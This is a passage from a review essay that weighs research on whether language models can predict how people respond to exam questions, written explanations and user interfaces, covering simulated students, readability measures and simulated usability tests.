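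It is less clear whether the comparison format itself improves predictions. Each question was in about 80 comparisons but received only one rating, and averaging reduces noise in either format. The prompts also differed, with the model told to act as an examinee when comparing questions and as an experienced question writer when rating them. With only five comparisons per question, the advantage of comparing shrank for Gemma 4 on USMLE (0.38 against 0.35) and disappeared on PANCE (0.40 against 0.41). A fair test would compare the results with an average of many ratings per question, which Xiong and colleagues did not collect. However, they cite a 2024 experiment by Raina and Gales with a much larger gap, in which ChatGPT-3.5 scored 0.40 on 658 reading questions by comparing them and 0.18 by rating them.

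Most judges came within about 5% of their final correlation after 10 to 15 comparisons per question. For 667 questions, that means roughly 7,000 to 10,000 prompts, compared with 667 for simple ratings. More comparisons did not help poor judges such as Gemma 3 27B, whose correlation on PANCE stayed at about 0.06.

Xiong and colleagues also had 13 open models take the exams without asking them to play weak students. Whether the models answered correctly was a poor predictor of human difficulty, with a correlation of at most 0.27 on either exam. The probability a model gave to the correct option predicted it better, with correlations of up to 0.33 on USMLE and 0.39 on PANCE. If a model answers two questions correctly but puts 98% on the right option in one and 45% in the other, people are more likely to miss the second. The probabilities therefore provide some information about difficulty even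 when a model makes few mistakes.

Finally, the researchers trained a simple statistical model on several hundred questions of known difficulty, using the comparisons, the examinee probabilities and surface features such as length. It reached 0.45 on USMLE and 0.48 on PANCE. Leaving out the examinee probabilities lowered these figures by 0.02 to 0.03, well within the margin of error. On USMLE, the model's typical error was 10% smaller than the error from always guessing the average difficulty.

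The method using the open models' pairwise comparisons only matched Claude Opus 5's direct ratings, which took one prompt per question. The advantage of the open models is that an exam board can run them on its own computers and keep unreleased questions secret, rather than sending them to an outside company. It is unknown whether comparing pairs would improve Claude's forecasts, because only the open models made comparisons.

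### Training on real students' answers

A researcher can show a model what weak students write instead of describing a weak student to it. Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, did this for questions with written answers, using Llama models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. They gave the model a question and a number for a student's ability, and trained it to reproduce that student's answer. The model learned to write like a student, but its answers did not follow the ability number closely.

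So they added a stage of preference training. They paired each student's real answer with another real answer to the same question, whose mark was less likely for a student of that ability. They estimated these likelihoods with a model similar to the Rasch model that allows partial credit. They then trained the simulator to prefer the likelier answer. A separate model, trained on human marking, scored thousands of simulated answers, and they estimated the difficulties by fitting a model to those scores.

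The researchers tested this on 49 reading questions for American sixth graders, with about 85,000 real answers, and on 50 Java programming exercises from a first-year university course. The table gives rank correlations with real difficulty for questions the simulator had not seen.

| Method | Reading | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play with no training | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Training on real answers | 0.58 | 0.36 |
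| Training on real answers, plus preference training (SMART) | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| No simulation: take the difficulty of the most similar known questions | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Training clearly helps. SMART's preference stage made the simulated students' answers match their assigned ability much more closely. On the reading questions, the correlation between the ability in the prompt and the mark the answer earned was 0.02 with no training, 0.52 after training on answers and 0.77 with SMART. The preference stage improved the difficulty ranking much less, and with about 50 questions in each set, the small differences mean little. SMART also overestimates the difficulty of tasks such as summing up a passage's main idea, because even its able students tend to list facts and lose marks.

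On the reading test, copying the difficulty of the most similar old question worked nearly as well as simulating thousands of students (last row of the table). Much of the benefit seems to come from having questions from the same exam whose difficulty is already known.

A model trained on one exam may not predict difficulty as well on another. Scarlatos and colleagues did not test this, since their test questions were new but came from the same exam and were answered by the same kind of student. In Raina and Gales's experiment, a model trained on 100,388 reading questions from another collection scored 0.39, no better than untrained ChatGPT-3.5 comparing questions in pairs.

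Predictions can be much more accurate within a single testing programme. Razavi and Powers (2026), whose work Xiong and colleagues summarise, had experts list 20 features that make a maths question hard and 13 for reading. A language model rated each question on these features, and a statistical model trained on real results combined the ratings to predict difficulty. The correlation between predicted and actual difficulty reached 0.87 across 5,170 questions. However, the questions run from kindergarten to fifth grade, and such a wide range of difficulty makes a high correlation easier to get.

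Training a model to predict difficulty sometimes improves its predictions only slightly. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared ConvBERT, a small language model trained for this task, with GPT-4.1, which had no such training, on items from a large reading and writing test. ConvBERT scored 0.63 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the real difficulty levels and 1 is perfect agreement.

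### Do simulated students make real students' mistakes?

Simulated students can predict average difficulty as long as they fail on the same questions as real students, even if they make different mistakes. The simulated classroom was not much better than chance at matching the most popular wrong answer, which suggests that the mistakes often differ.

Direct judgement is no better at this. In *FoundationalASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) released 1.7 million answers by 5,000 students on an American maths platform and tested four open models on them. For 236 multiple-choice questions, the models named the most common wrong answer 36% to 48% of the time, against 36% for guessing. Three of the four did worse than guessing at naming the least common wrong answer. In another test, the models used a student's record of at least 50 earlier problems to predict the student's exact answer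 to the next one. When that answer was wrong, no model predicted it more than 14% of the time. Longer records did not improve the models' predictions of whether the student would answer correctly.

A student's misconception should also affect which feedback helps. Suppose a pupil thinks that 82 − 25 is 63 because she subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column. A remark about borrowing from the tens might correct her, but "That's wrong, try again" or advice about a different error probably would not. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) tested whether models playing students respond this way. They told seven models to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer, then supplied feedback that addressed the misconception, feedback that addressed a different one, or only a statement that the answer was wrong. Their score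 is the rate of switching to the correct answer after feedback on the student's own misconception, minus the average rate after the other two kinds. A score near 0 means that the content of the feedback makes no difference.

On arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS 120B switched to the correct answer 96%, 94% and 93% of the time, for a score of 0.02. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.10, one of the highest results. The models best able to solve the problems were the least selective, which fits the "curse of knowledge", in which any hint of an error makes a model revert to the correct answer.

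The test is somewhat harsh because the prompt gave the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the model had to work out which feedback was relevant. But in a variant where models first explained the wrong answer, several described the misconception coherently and then dropped it at the first correction. A more serious problem is that no real students took the test, so nobody knows what a human class would score. Training on invented examples of the desired behaviour raised one small model's score by 0.56 on the arithmetic problems, and part of the improvement carried over to a second dataset. This training makes the simulated student less likely to give up a misconception, but not necessarily more realistic.

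Another approach is to build specific errors into a simulator. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) describes one that links wrong options to the solution step that would produce them if it were done incorrectly, such as inverting a fraction. A language model proposes the links, and a person checks that the faulty step leads to that option. This takes human time for every question, and some options result from two errors at once. A matching answer also doesn't prove that the reasoning matches. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) stresses that several lines of faulty reasoning can lead to the same answer.

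### Why the classroom worked when role prompts failed

Li and colleagues found that telling models to act as weak students hardly changed their scores, which seems to contradict the classroom result. The choice of models and prompts partly explains the difference. GPT-5 makes few mistakes in any role, whereas the Gemma models solved only 56% to 83% of their questions. The classroom prompts also described what each kind of student can do, while Li and colleagues' prompts did not. Descriptions are not enough on their own, however, since the untrained role-players in the SMART experiments did not follow theirs.

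Repeated sampling probably matters as much. If a model misses one question once in a hundred tries and another once in ten, it will probably get both right when it answers each only once. Three hundred answers to each question reveal the difference. The probabilities of the answer options give similar information in the medical study, which didn't ask the models to act weak. Some of the classroom's success may therefore come from repeated sampling rather than role-play. The natural control would be 300 answers from the same model with no role, which Acquaye and colleagues did not run.

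The questions also differ, and that can have a large effect. With the same model and method, the figure dropped to 0.31 on Eedi.

### What a test developer can use

These correlations can be expressed as the number of real students whose results would predict difficulty equally well. Suppose that on average 60% of students answer a question correctly, and that the share varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. If *n* randomly chosen students try every question, their results will correlate with the true shares at about √(0.04 / (0.04 + 0.20/n)). The correlation is 0.41 for one student, 0.53 for two, 0.82 for ten and 0.93 for thirty. On these assumptions, the best medical forecasts predict difficulty as well as testing one or two examinees, and the best simulated classroom does as well as testing about ten.

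Forecasts are most useful when a developer can't show the questions to even ten students, or has too many drafts to try them all. The developer can use forecasts to put practice questions in rough order, choose a trial set with a good spread of difficulty, and flag drafts that look far too easy or too hard, so an editor can check them. Xiong and colleagues also suggest using forecasts as a starting estimate when there are few real answers. That is reasonable, but the forecast will soon matter little as more answers come in.

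Predictions of difficulty are still not reliable enough for setting a pass mark. They also can't replace a trial with students, which shows how well a question separates strong students from weak ones as well as how hard it is. When Worden and colleagues asked four models which of two questions separates students better, all four did worse than chance, perhaps because they treated the harder question as the better one. Wrong options proposed by a model also need to be tested on students, since models can't reliably predict which ones students will find tempting.

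Before relying on any of these methods, an exam board should test it on its own retired questions, for which it already has results. A hundred questions would be enough to tell a correlation of 0.3 from one of 0.7.

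## Can models tell whether a reader will follow an explanation?

Researchers have to decide how to measure whether readers followed an explanation, because there are no marks to check a forecast against, as there are for an exam. The measure they choose can change the answer.

Suppose a leaflet tells patients, "This drug cuts your risk of a stroke in half." In the trial behind that claim, 20 of every 1,000 people who didn't take the drug had a stroke within five years, compared with 10 of every 1,000 who did.

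| Outcome | Test | How the leaflet does |
|---|---|---|
| The text reads easily | Readability formulas, reading times | Very well |
| Readers say they understood it | Ratings | Probably very well |
| Readers can answer questions on it | "Of 1,000 people who take the drug, how many does it save from a stroke?" | Badly: the answer is 10, but the leaflet omits it and "half" suggests 500 |
| Readers can apply it to a new case | "Your friend's risk is 4 in 1,000. What would it be with the drug?" | Badly, for anyone who thinks the drug saves half of those who take it |

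A common readability formula, Flesch Reading Ease, uses only the lengths of words and sentences:

Score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The leaflet's sentence has ten words of one syllable each, so it scores 112, well above the 90 that marks a text as very easy. The same ten words in random order would also score 112.

### Where readers slow down

Reading times measure ease more directly, and a language model can help predict them without anyone asking it for an opinion. Before each word of a text, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The surprisal of the word that does come is

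surprisal = −log P(word | preceding words)

With base-2 logarithms, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. After "She spread butter on her", "toast" has a low surprisal and "passport" a high one, and most readers will look at "passport" for longer.

In 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is given the words before it, predicted people's reading times less well when it came from larger language models. They suggested that large models have memorised so much text that they assign high probabilities to rare names and other words that still slow people down. This resembles the curse of knowledge in the exam studies.

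Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, compared surprisal with the ratings that models give when asked. They tracked the eyes of 638 adults, 278 of them reading in a second language, as they read news articles in either the original version or one simplified by language teachers. For each passage and sentence, they measured how much the simplification helped, since readers of an easier text spend less time on each word, skip more words and go back less often. They then checked whether each readability method's score changed most where the simplification had helped most. Comparing two versions of the same passage keeps the topic constant, which matters because formulas can look good just by distinguishing hard topics from easy ones.

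Six language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, rated the school grade level of each text. Their ratings correlated weakly, and often not significantly, with the change in reading ease. The same was true of most of the traditional formulas and both of the commercial systems that schools use. Ratings from 1 to 100 did no better, though they can separate two versions of a paragraph more finely than whole-number grades can. The best predictor overall was average surprisal, calculated with Pythia 70M, a model about a thousandth the size of Llama 3.3 70B, one of the six that gave ratings.

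So a model's word probabilities can contain information about readers that its stated ratings lack, and answer probabilities also helped to predict the difficulty of medical questions. The comparison puts the large models at a slight disadvantage, since the prompts asked for a grade or a readability score, not a prediction of reading speed. Word length and word frequency also did well, and neither requires a language model. Because the main analysis used surprisal from a very small model, it doesn't show whether surprisal from the largest current models still fits human reading worse.

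### Do models rate explanations as people do?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, asked people and models to judge explanations of a small AI system that uses four measurements to tell two species of iris apart. One type of explanation, called LIME, lists how strongly each measurement pushed the system towards one species or the other. A second type shows similar flowers and how the system classified them. A third condition had no explanation. The judges were 38 people, GPT-4o and a small model from Mistral, and each model did the whole task 38 times.

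In the subjective part, judges rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the explanation was understandable, satisfying, complete, useful and trustworthy. People, GPT-4o and Mistral all rated having no explanation worst. On understandability, neither model's ratings differed significantly from people's for either type of explanation. On the other four scales, GPT-4o's ratings were close to people's for LIME but not for the similar flowers, and the reverse was true of Mistral. GPT-4o also rated the two types differently on every scale, whereas people's ratings of the two did not differ significantly. A designer who used GPT-4o to choose between them would therefore have picked one as better when users had no significant preference. Running GPT-4o 38 times did not prevent this, because its answers barely varied.

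The objective part asked each judge to name the species with the help of the explanation. People's accuracy differed significantly with and without an explanation, but GPT-4o's did not, so a developer who tested only GPT-4o would have concluded that the explanations made no difference. These figures measure how well each model did the task itself. The study did not ask either model to predict how many people would name the right species. The task also doesn't test whether people can apply an explanation to a new case, because each explanation was about the flower in front of them. Testing that would require asking people to predict the system's answer for a flower that came with no explanation.

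Anyone who judges explanations also has to know which mistakes bother readers most. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, compared human and model judgments of mistakes in Chinese picture captions. They took correct captions, such as one about a man in a yellow top playing tennis, and changed one Chinese character so that the man became a woman or a boy, or the top became purple or an overcoat. Twenty-five students and four models scored the faulty captions from 0 to 100.

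The students marked down errors of gender most, then colour, age and type of clothing. When the models compared captions with a correct text rather than a picture, their scores correlated with the students' at 0.72 to 0.78. But the students scored colour errors about 16 points lower than age errors on average, while three of the four models scored the two about the same. Only Doubao, a model from ByteDance, put the four kinds of error in the students' order, and many of the differences between its scores were too small to be significant. An editor who relied on one of the other models would let through wrong colours that readers find glaring.

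Sun and colleagues think the models have learned social norms about gender but lack the perceptual mechanisms that make colour stand out to people. This is a guess that their experiment doesn't test. The human ranking also differed in an earlier study, which found colour errors the worst and age errors the mildest, although both studies put colour and gender in the worst two.

### Writing for a particular reader

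If a model can judge what different readers will follow, it should be able to write for each of them. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-Why*, had GPT-4 answer 400 "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour, for adults whose education had ended at elementary school, high school or graduate school. Raters who did not know the intended level guessed it correctly about 50% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and thought most of the explanations were for high-school readers.

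For comparison, the researchers searched the web for explanations of 40 of the questions at each level, and raters matched 79% of these. This human baseline is generous. The graduate-level explanations came from journals and research papers, and the elementary ones from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers, so the texts already showed signs of their intended audience. The researchers also only had to find suitable explanations, which is easier than writing them.

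GPT-4 adjusted its style only a little for readers with different levels of education. Its answers had average Flesch reading-ease scores of 54 for elementary school, 46 for high school and 35 for graduate school. A score of 54 usually indicates a text for the last years of high school, but the elementary readers were meant to have only about a fourth-grade education.

The researchers also asked people at each level whether an explanation told them something new and whether it connected with what they already knew. They used only GPT-4 explanations that the raters had placed at the right level, which should have helped the model. Readers still found the web explanations about 20% more informative in relative terms. Among people with graduate training in physics, only 19% of questions had a GPT-4 explanation at their level that both told them something new and connected with what they knew.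 These results are self-reported, the study did not test what anyone had learned, and the GPT-4 version dates from 2023.

Education is also a crude guide to what someone can follow, since a physicist reading about tax law may need the simple version. In one experiment in *Know Your Audience* (2024), the readers who knew least about a topic said simpler machine-written summaries of research were much easier to understand, while readers who knew it well reported little or no benefit.

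If models can't reliably write for a stated reader, they might still be able to play that reader and edit a text until it suits them. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested GPT-4o in this role. As a simulated user, GPT-4o revised a series of summaries from a summarising program to suit an audience such as young children watching television. Two versions of the program learned from the revisions, and a third did not. With simulated users, summaries from both learning versions needed much less editing after just one revised example, but did not improve further.

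The researchers then ran a similar experiment with people. One version that learned from edits showed no significant improvement. The other improved, but its users had mostly deleted sentences, which the researchers suspect was due to fatigue. They concluded that learning from edits was not worth the extra computing, the opposite of what the simulation suggested. But the experiment is a poor basis for rejecting the method, because only 30 of the 76 recruits remained after dropouts and exclusions, in groups of 8 to 13.

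The difference in editing style is better established. When editing for children, GPT-4o rewrote whole summaries in simple words, while people often just cut text. GPT-4o's versions were longer, averaging 157 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 88, but scored as easier to read on the Flesch formula, at 77 against 64. No children read either version, so nobody knows which they would have followed better.

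### From ratings to test scores

The largest study to measure both what readers report and how well they answer questions comes from Google. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) gave 4,563 adults short texts on subjects outside their expertise, with two five-option questions on each text. Some people read the originals and others read versions simplified by Gemini. With the text in view, readers of the originals got 44.3% of the questions right, compared with 48.2% for readers of the simplified versions.

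Accuracy rose the most on medical research texts, by 14.6 percentage points. It rose by 38 points on one question about a disease that combines scarring of the lungs with emphysema. The original describes "unexpectedly preserved lung volumes" alongside impaired gas exchange. In the rewrite, the lung volume stays about the same but the lungs can't exchange gases properly.

Readers of the simplified texts were also more confident in their answers and found the task easier, by 0.24 and 0.33 points respectively on a five-point scale. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension, because it improved more consistently than accuracy did. The breakdown by subject is better evidence for this than the overall changes, since a 0.24-point rise in confidence isn't obviously bigger than a four-percentage-point rise in accuracy. Confidence rose significantly for the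 biology and literature texts, but the researchers don't report better scores for either subject.

A smaller study found no link between ratings and comprehension. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 adults without medical training read three expert-written summaries of health research, then three that GPT-5.2 wrote for them after they had asked it questions. They rated the personalised summaries higher and scored higher on comprehension questions about them. But across readers, no correlation between ratings and comprehension exceeded 0.08 in either direction. With only 50 people, the true correlation could still be about 0.3, and the many perfect scores made a link harder to detect.

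According to Chan and colleagues, readers in an earlier experiment by Guo, Sohn and colleagues (*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, 2025) understood human-written summaries better than model-written ones but rated the two similarly. A model could therefore predict readers' ratings perfectly and still choose the summary they understand less well. This is a serious problem for anyone who must approve AI work based on its explanation. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers preferred a model's simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements, but they may not have understood it better.

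Researchers have mostly tested automatic scores of simplified text on whether they match people's ratings, which is the easier test, and many scores fail it. Guo and colleagues found that automatic scores of plain-language summaries did not reflect human judgement. In *Evaluating LLMs for Targeted Concept Simplification for Domain-Specific Texts* (2024), no automatic score, including Flesch, tracked people's ratings of whether a rewrite made a difficult concept easier to understand. According to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), researchers still often rely on readability formulas because human evaluation is slow and expensive.

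A simplified text can also score well because it leaves things out, as the stroke leaflet does. In *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) tested for such omissions by asking people comprehension questions about texts that nine automatic systems had simplified. Even with the best of the systems trained on example simplifications, readers found at least 14% of the questions unanswerable. Those systems are older than today's chatbots, but a formula that counts syllables would still miss such omissions.

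Google's researchers used one Gemini model to rate readability from 1 to 10 and another to check for lost, added or distorted claims. A third used their scores to revise the simplifying prompt over 824 rounds. The resulting texts improved comprehension on average, so the scores were somewhat useful as a target. But the researchers did not report whether the texts whose readability ratings rose most also helped readers most, so their results don't show whether the rating can predict comprehension.

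### The forecasts nobody asked for

Reading ease is the only one of the four outcomes for which these studies compared a model's scores with how a text affected readers' behaviour. Surprisal from a small model matched that behaviour better than large models' ratings did. Models' ratings of understanding resemble people's self-reports when the contrast is broad, such as an explanation versus none, but are unreliable for choosing between two reasonable explanations.

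No study had a model predict what share of readers would answer a question correctly after reading each of two explanations. The nearest evidence is the exam research, but there models predicted which questions are hard, while a writer needs to know which of two texts will make the same question easier.

Google's experiment could provide the data for this test. It covers 62 questions, each with results for an original text and a rewrite. The rewrites helped a great deal on some questions and seemed to hurt on others. A researcher could show a current model both versions and ask it to predict the change in readers' accuracy, then ask experienced editors to do the same. None of these studies tested whether readers can apply an explanation to a new case. That would require new questions like the one about the friend's risk of a stroke, and new readers to answer them.

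## Can models find the places where users of an interface get confused?

Confusion is easier to record with an interface than with prose, because a confused user clicks on the wrong thing. Designers have several methods for observing these mistakes before they release a product, and researchers have had language models imitate three of those methods.

In a usability test, people try to use a product to complete a task, such as booking a flight, while a researcher watches where they hesitate, go wrong or give up. In a first-click test, people get a task and a still image of a screen, and the researcher records only where they would click first. Because the test needs only an image, a designer can run it on an early sketch.

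A cognitive walkthrough covers a task one screen at a time, using four questions about a newcomer. Will they try to achieve the right result? Will they notice that the correct action is available? Will they connect that action with the result they want? After acting, will they see that they are getting closer to it? Users can answer these questions by thinking aloud as they go. An expert can also answer them by imagining users, which makes the walkthrough a forecast of how people will behave.

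### Where people click and where GPT clicks

*What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to repeat 12 first-click tests that organisations had already run with real people. The original tests had 3,431 participants and 45 tasks, on nine desktop websites, two phone apps and a set of diagrams. GPT-4.1 received the same instructions and images as the participants. It also received a list of clickable elements, with the label and position of each, because the models had proved bad at giving coordinates. In the main version, the researchers described the age, education, personality and relevant experience of the whole sample to the model and asked it to estimate how many of these people would click each element.

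The element the model clicked most was also the one people clicked most in 71% of tasks, but the overall pattern of its clicks differed significantly from people's in 53%. On average, people clicked nine different elements per task, and the model clicked about five. It usually gave nearly all its clicks to one element, which Kuric and colleagues call the "victor", and scattered the rest over elements that few or no people had clicked.

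The 71% match rate is weaker evidence than it seems because it includes tasks whose wording gave the answer away, where people also mostly clicked the same element. Designers would most want to know the match rate for tasks in which many people went wrong, which the overall figure doesn't show. There is also no human baseline, because nobody asked designers to predict the same clicks.

People made mistakes that almost never appeared in the simulation. They chose labels that resembled the right one but meant something else. They expected banners to be clickable, and when nothing on the screen looked right, some went to the contact page. GPT's simulated clicks went to the search box when most people had used the menus, or to social media buttons that would have taken them off the site.

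Every "victor" was related in meaning to the task. Designers name buttons after what they expect people to do, so a model that matches the words of the task to the words on the screen will often find the button the designer had in mind. Kuric and colleagues conclude that when those words are close in meaning, the model predicts the designer's intention better than it predicts users' behaviour. They base this on their reading of the click patterns rather than on a count, and the "victor" was not always the right answer.

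In an invented example, the task is to replace a lost card on a library's website. The link called "Replace a lost card" is at the bottom of the page, under the opening hours. At the top is a large button called "My account", which doesn't lead to replacement cards.

| Element (all figures invented) | Clicks by 100 real people | Clicks by 100 simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| "My account", large button at the top | 55 | 9 |
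| "Join the library", main menu | 16 | 0 |
| "Contact us", main menu | 12 | 0 |
| Search box | 7 | 5 |
| "Replace a lost card", bottom of the page | 10 | 86 |

A real visitor clicks a button near the top of the page that could plausibly deal with cards, and never reaches the bottom. The simulated visitor is given the text of every link and picks the one that repeats the wording of the task. From the simulation, the library would conclude that 86% of visitors find the link, when 90% of real visitors miss it, and would leave the link where it is.

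The list of elements in the GPT experiment may have encouraged this kind of error, since a list gives a tiny link the same prominence as a large button. In *Through Their Eyes* (2026), a small model's clicks on a page of film recommendations came closest to people's when it was shown the page itself, and text descriptions lost much of the effect of layout. But GPT also had the image, so it is unclear how much the list mattered. The simulated people also tended to say they had noticed essential information on the screen, even where real people had missed it.

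Having GPT-4.1 play one person at a time made the results much worse. Nearly all its simulated people clicked the same element, however different their descriptions, and the pattern of clicks differed from that of real people in 96% of tasks. In the exam research, a simulated classroom did far better than a direct estimate, so neither method is always better. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's latest model at the time, spread its clicks a little more widely when it reasoned before answering, but it did not match people significantly better.

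All three authors work at UXtweak, which runs a user research platform, and they argue that designers should not rely on language models to predict behaviour at all. Their data are good evidence against substituting simulated clicks for real ones, but weaker evidence against asking a model where people might go wrong, because the researchers never asked it that question.

### Asking where people will stumble

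Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) studied this question in *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough*. They first had GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro carry out tasks in two phone apps, one for learning languages and one for booking trips. One copy of the model ran the session and presented the screens, while another played the user and explained each choice. The researchers compared 16 of these runs with walkthroughs by ten people, five for each app. They counted a "potential failure point" wherever the person or model expressed confusion or uncertainty.

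| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Average steps per completed task | 10.4 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Average failure points noted | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The people identified ten failure points in total, and the models identified three. One participant, looking for a lesson about food and drink, couldn't decide between "courses" and "everyday conversation". The model ranked one above the other and moved on without flagging that the choice might confuse anyone. People also tried tabs in no particular order, or went back to the wrong one because they misremembered where they had seen a feature. The model had a complete record of every screen it had visited, so it could hardly make that mistake.

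In a second experiment, the models had to rate each screen as "not at all", "slightly" or "very" confusing as they went through the app. All six runs now predicted the screens that had confused people, with odds ratios of about 2 to 7.5. With an odds ratio of 5.5, if people were confused by 10% of the screens a model didn't flag, they would be confused by about 38% of those it did. Confusion would then be 3.8 times as likely on the flagged screens, not 5.5 times, and most flags would still be false alarms. When the models rated the screens one at a time, without doing the task, only two of the six runs predicted human confusion significantly.

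So a model can use an app differently from a person and still give some indication of where people will struggle. But part of the improvement may be due to the answer format. The original prompt also told the models to describe anything confusing, but the format it required had no field for confusion.

The test was also small, with ten participants, eight of them aged 18 to 23. The researchers had built the tasks around places where they expected trouble. Odds ratios don't show how many of the ten failure points the models caught, or whether a designer would have caught more in an hour.

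### Sixty simulated shoppers

A company could also run a usability test with simulated people. *UXAGENT* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates thousands of personas with a chosen mix of incomes and genders, and gives each one control of a web browser. A fast process reads the page, plans and clicks, while a slower one reflects on what has happened and produces stray thoughts to imitate a wandering mind. Afterwards, a researcher can replay the session and interview the simulated user.

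Sixty of these shoppers visited a test website to buy a jacket, and 45 bought one. Five professional user researchers then studied the records as if they were running the test themselves. They found the behaviour "not like real humans", partly because the shoppers' recorded thoughts were so detailed, but also "very helpful" for planning a study. One pointed out how hard it is to find even five or ten people for a pilot.

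The way the five researchers used the records is a little worrying. Most of them noticed that simulated non-binary shoppers bought less often. One suspected a shortage of unisex jackets, and found a non-binary shopper who had searched for a unisex jacket, opened a women's one and bought nothing. A longer version of the paper, also called *UXAGENT* (2025), treats this as proof of the hypothesis. But it is one session by one simulated shopper, and the model may have been acting out a stereotype, as another researcher worried. The researcher who suspected the shortage also looked for a pattern among shoppers called Jake, though the system had assigned the names at random.

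Lu and colleagues intend the system to help improve a study before real people take part, and they did not compare its simulated shoppers with real ones. The system reads a simplified version of the page's code, without images or layout, so it would not be able to detect that the link in the library example was hard to see.

### Training on damaged websites

These studies all used models trained for other purposes. Developers usually train computer-use agents (models that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard) to complete tasks. This rewards an agent for getting past a bad design, but not for noticing it.

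In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, Gao, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) tried to train this missing skill. They had a coding agent build 879 working imitations of popular websites, then make 1,707 damaged versions that each broke a rule of good design, such as the rule that users should be able to undo their actions. They also collected 510 judgements from 17 people with design training, who each time chose the more usable of two undamaged versions of a site. These judgements were the only human data, so the study had no record of where users had gone wrong.

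Three agents each explored a site for up to 50 steps and gave it a usability score from 0 to 100. Training favoured runs that scored the undamaged version of a site above the damaged one by a set margin. This improved the agents' ability to pick the better site by an average of 22.6%. On the damaged sites, where a perfect result is 1, the best agent improved from about 0.38, which is worse than chance, to 0.63. It scored 0.61 at matching designers' preferences, but the designers often disagreed with each other, which limited how high any agent could score.

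The improvement barely carried over to real websites. Three of the researchers checked the problems that the best agent reported, giving 1 point if a problem was valid, half a point if it was true only of the agent's own session, and nothing if the agent had made it up. Training raised the average score from 0.44 to 0.62 on the imitation sites, but only from 0.37 to 0.39 on real ones. Some of the half points were for login checks that blocked the agent but would not trouble a person.

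Other cases are harder to judge. On Craigslist, the agent clicked "prev" to get back to its search results, landed on a listing for a different phone, and later reported that the navigation seemed inconsistent. The way back was a small arrow between "prev" and "next". A person could easily make the same mistake, but no people took part in that test.

### From a plausible problem to a head count

A designer might want a model to suggest a plausible problem, find most of the real ones, or estimate how many users each one affects. The amount of evidence needed to trust the model differs greatly between these tasks.

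Models can already suggest plausible problems. The walkthrough results are evidence of this, and so is *Synthetic TLX*, in which Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) made mock shopping sites harder in two ways. In one version, single items had sold out, so shoppers had to work out that they needed a multipack, and they had to verify an address before signing up. In the other, the layout was poor: product names appeared only when the pointer passed over a picture, and sizes were numbers that a separate guide explained. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the sites and forecast how much effort people would report. It rated both versions as harder than the ordinary one, as the 54 human shoppers did, and its comments mentioned most of the planted difficulties. Such suggestions are useful if someone checks them, though on real websites the checking may take longer than the list is worth.

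There is little evidence that models find most of the real problems. Zhong and colleagues cite SimUser, a 2024 system that found 80% of the usability issues that 48 people had uncovered. However, its simulated users never used the real app, because a second model stood in for it. In the walkthroughs, the models noted only three failure points, compared with people's ten, until they were prompted to rate every screen.

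Agents also skip some behaviour that reveals problems. According to *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026), they correct themselves less than people do and often leave out side goals such as looking for help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 31 models with 451 people, found that simulated users push back less than people do when an AI assistant gets something wrong and often rate it higher.

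Models do better with text-based terminal programs. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), tasks that took people more effort also tended to take agents more effort, and an agent's route resembled a person's about as closely as two people's routes resembled each other. An agent taking unusually long over a task may therefore be a useful sign that people will struggle with it. Agents may also represent some users better than others. *SusBench* (2025) found them a useful proxy for how young, well-educated online shoppers avoid deceptive designs, but this is little evidence about people who rarely shop online.

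Models can't yet reliably estimate how many users a problem affects, or even tell which of two problems is worse. On the mock shopping sites, people found the poor layout more burdensome than the sold-out items, but Gemini predicted the reverse with all four prompt styles.

The most direct test of head counts comes from advertising rather than usability. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) compared simulations with 67 real experiments in which an online shop showed customers two versions of its marketing material and counted clicks. Each simulation used 1,000 agents, each modelled on a real customer. The simulations predicted the direction of the effect correctly 70% of the time, compared with 57% for always predicting an improvement. Hut and Masoero don't count this as clear evidence of skill, because the agents leaned towards predicting improvements and most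 of the real effects were improvements. The predicted effects were also far too large, with an average error several times the size of a typical real effect. *SimGym* (2026), however, reports that agents browsing live online shops can reliably predict the results of such experiments.

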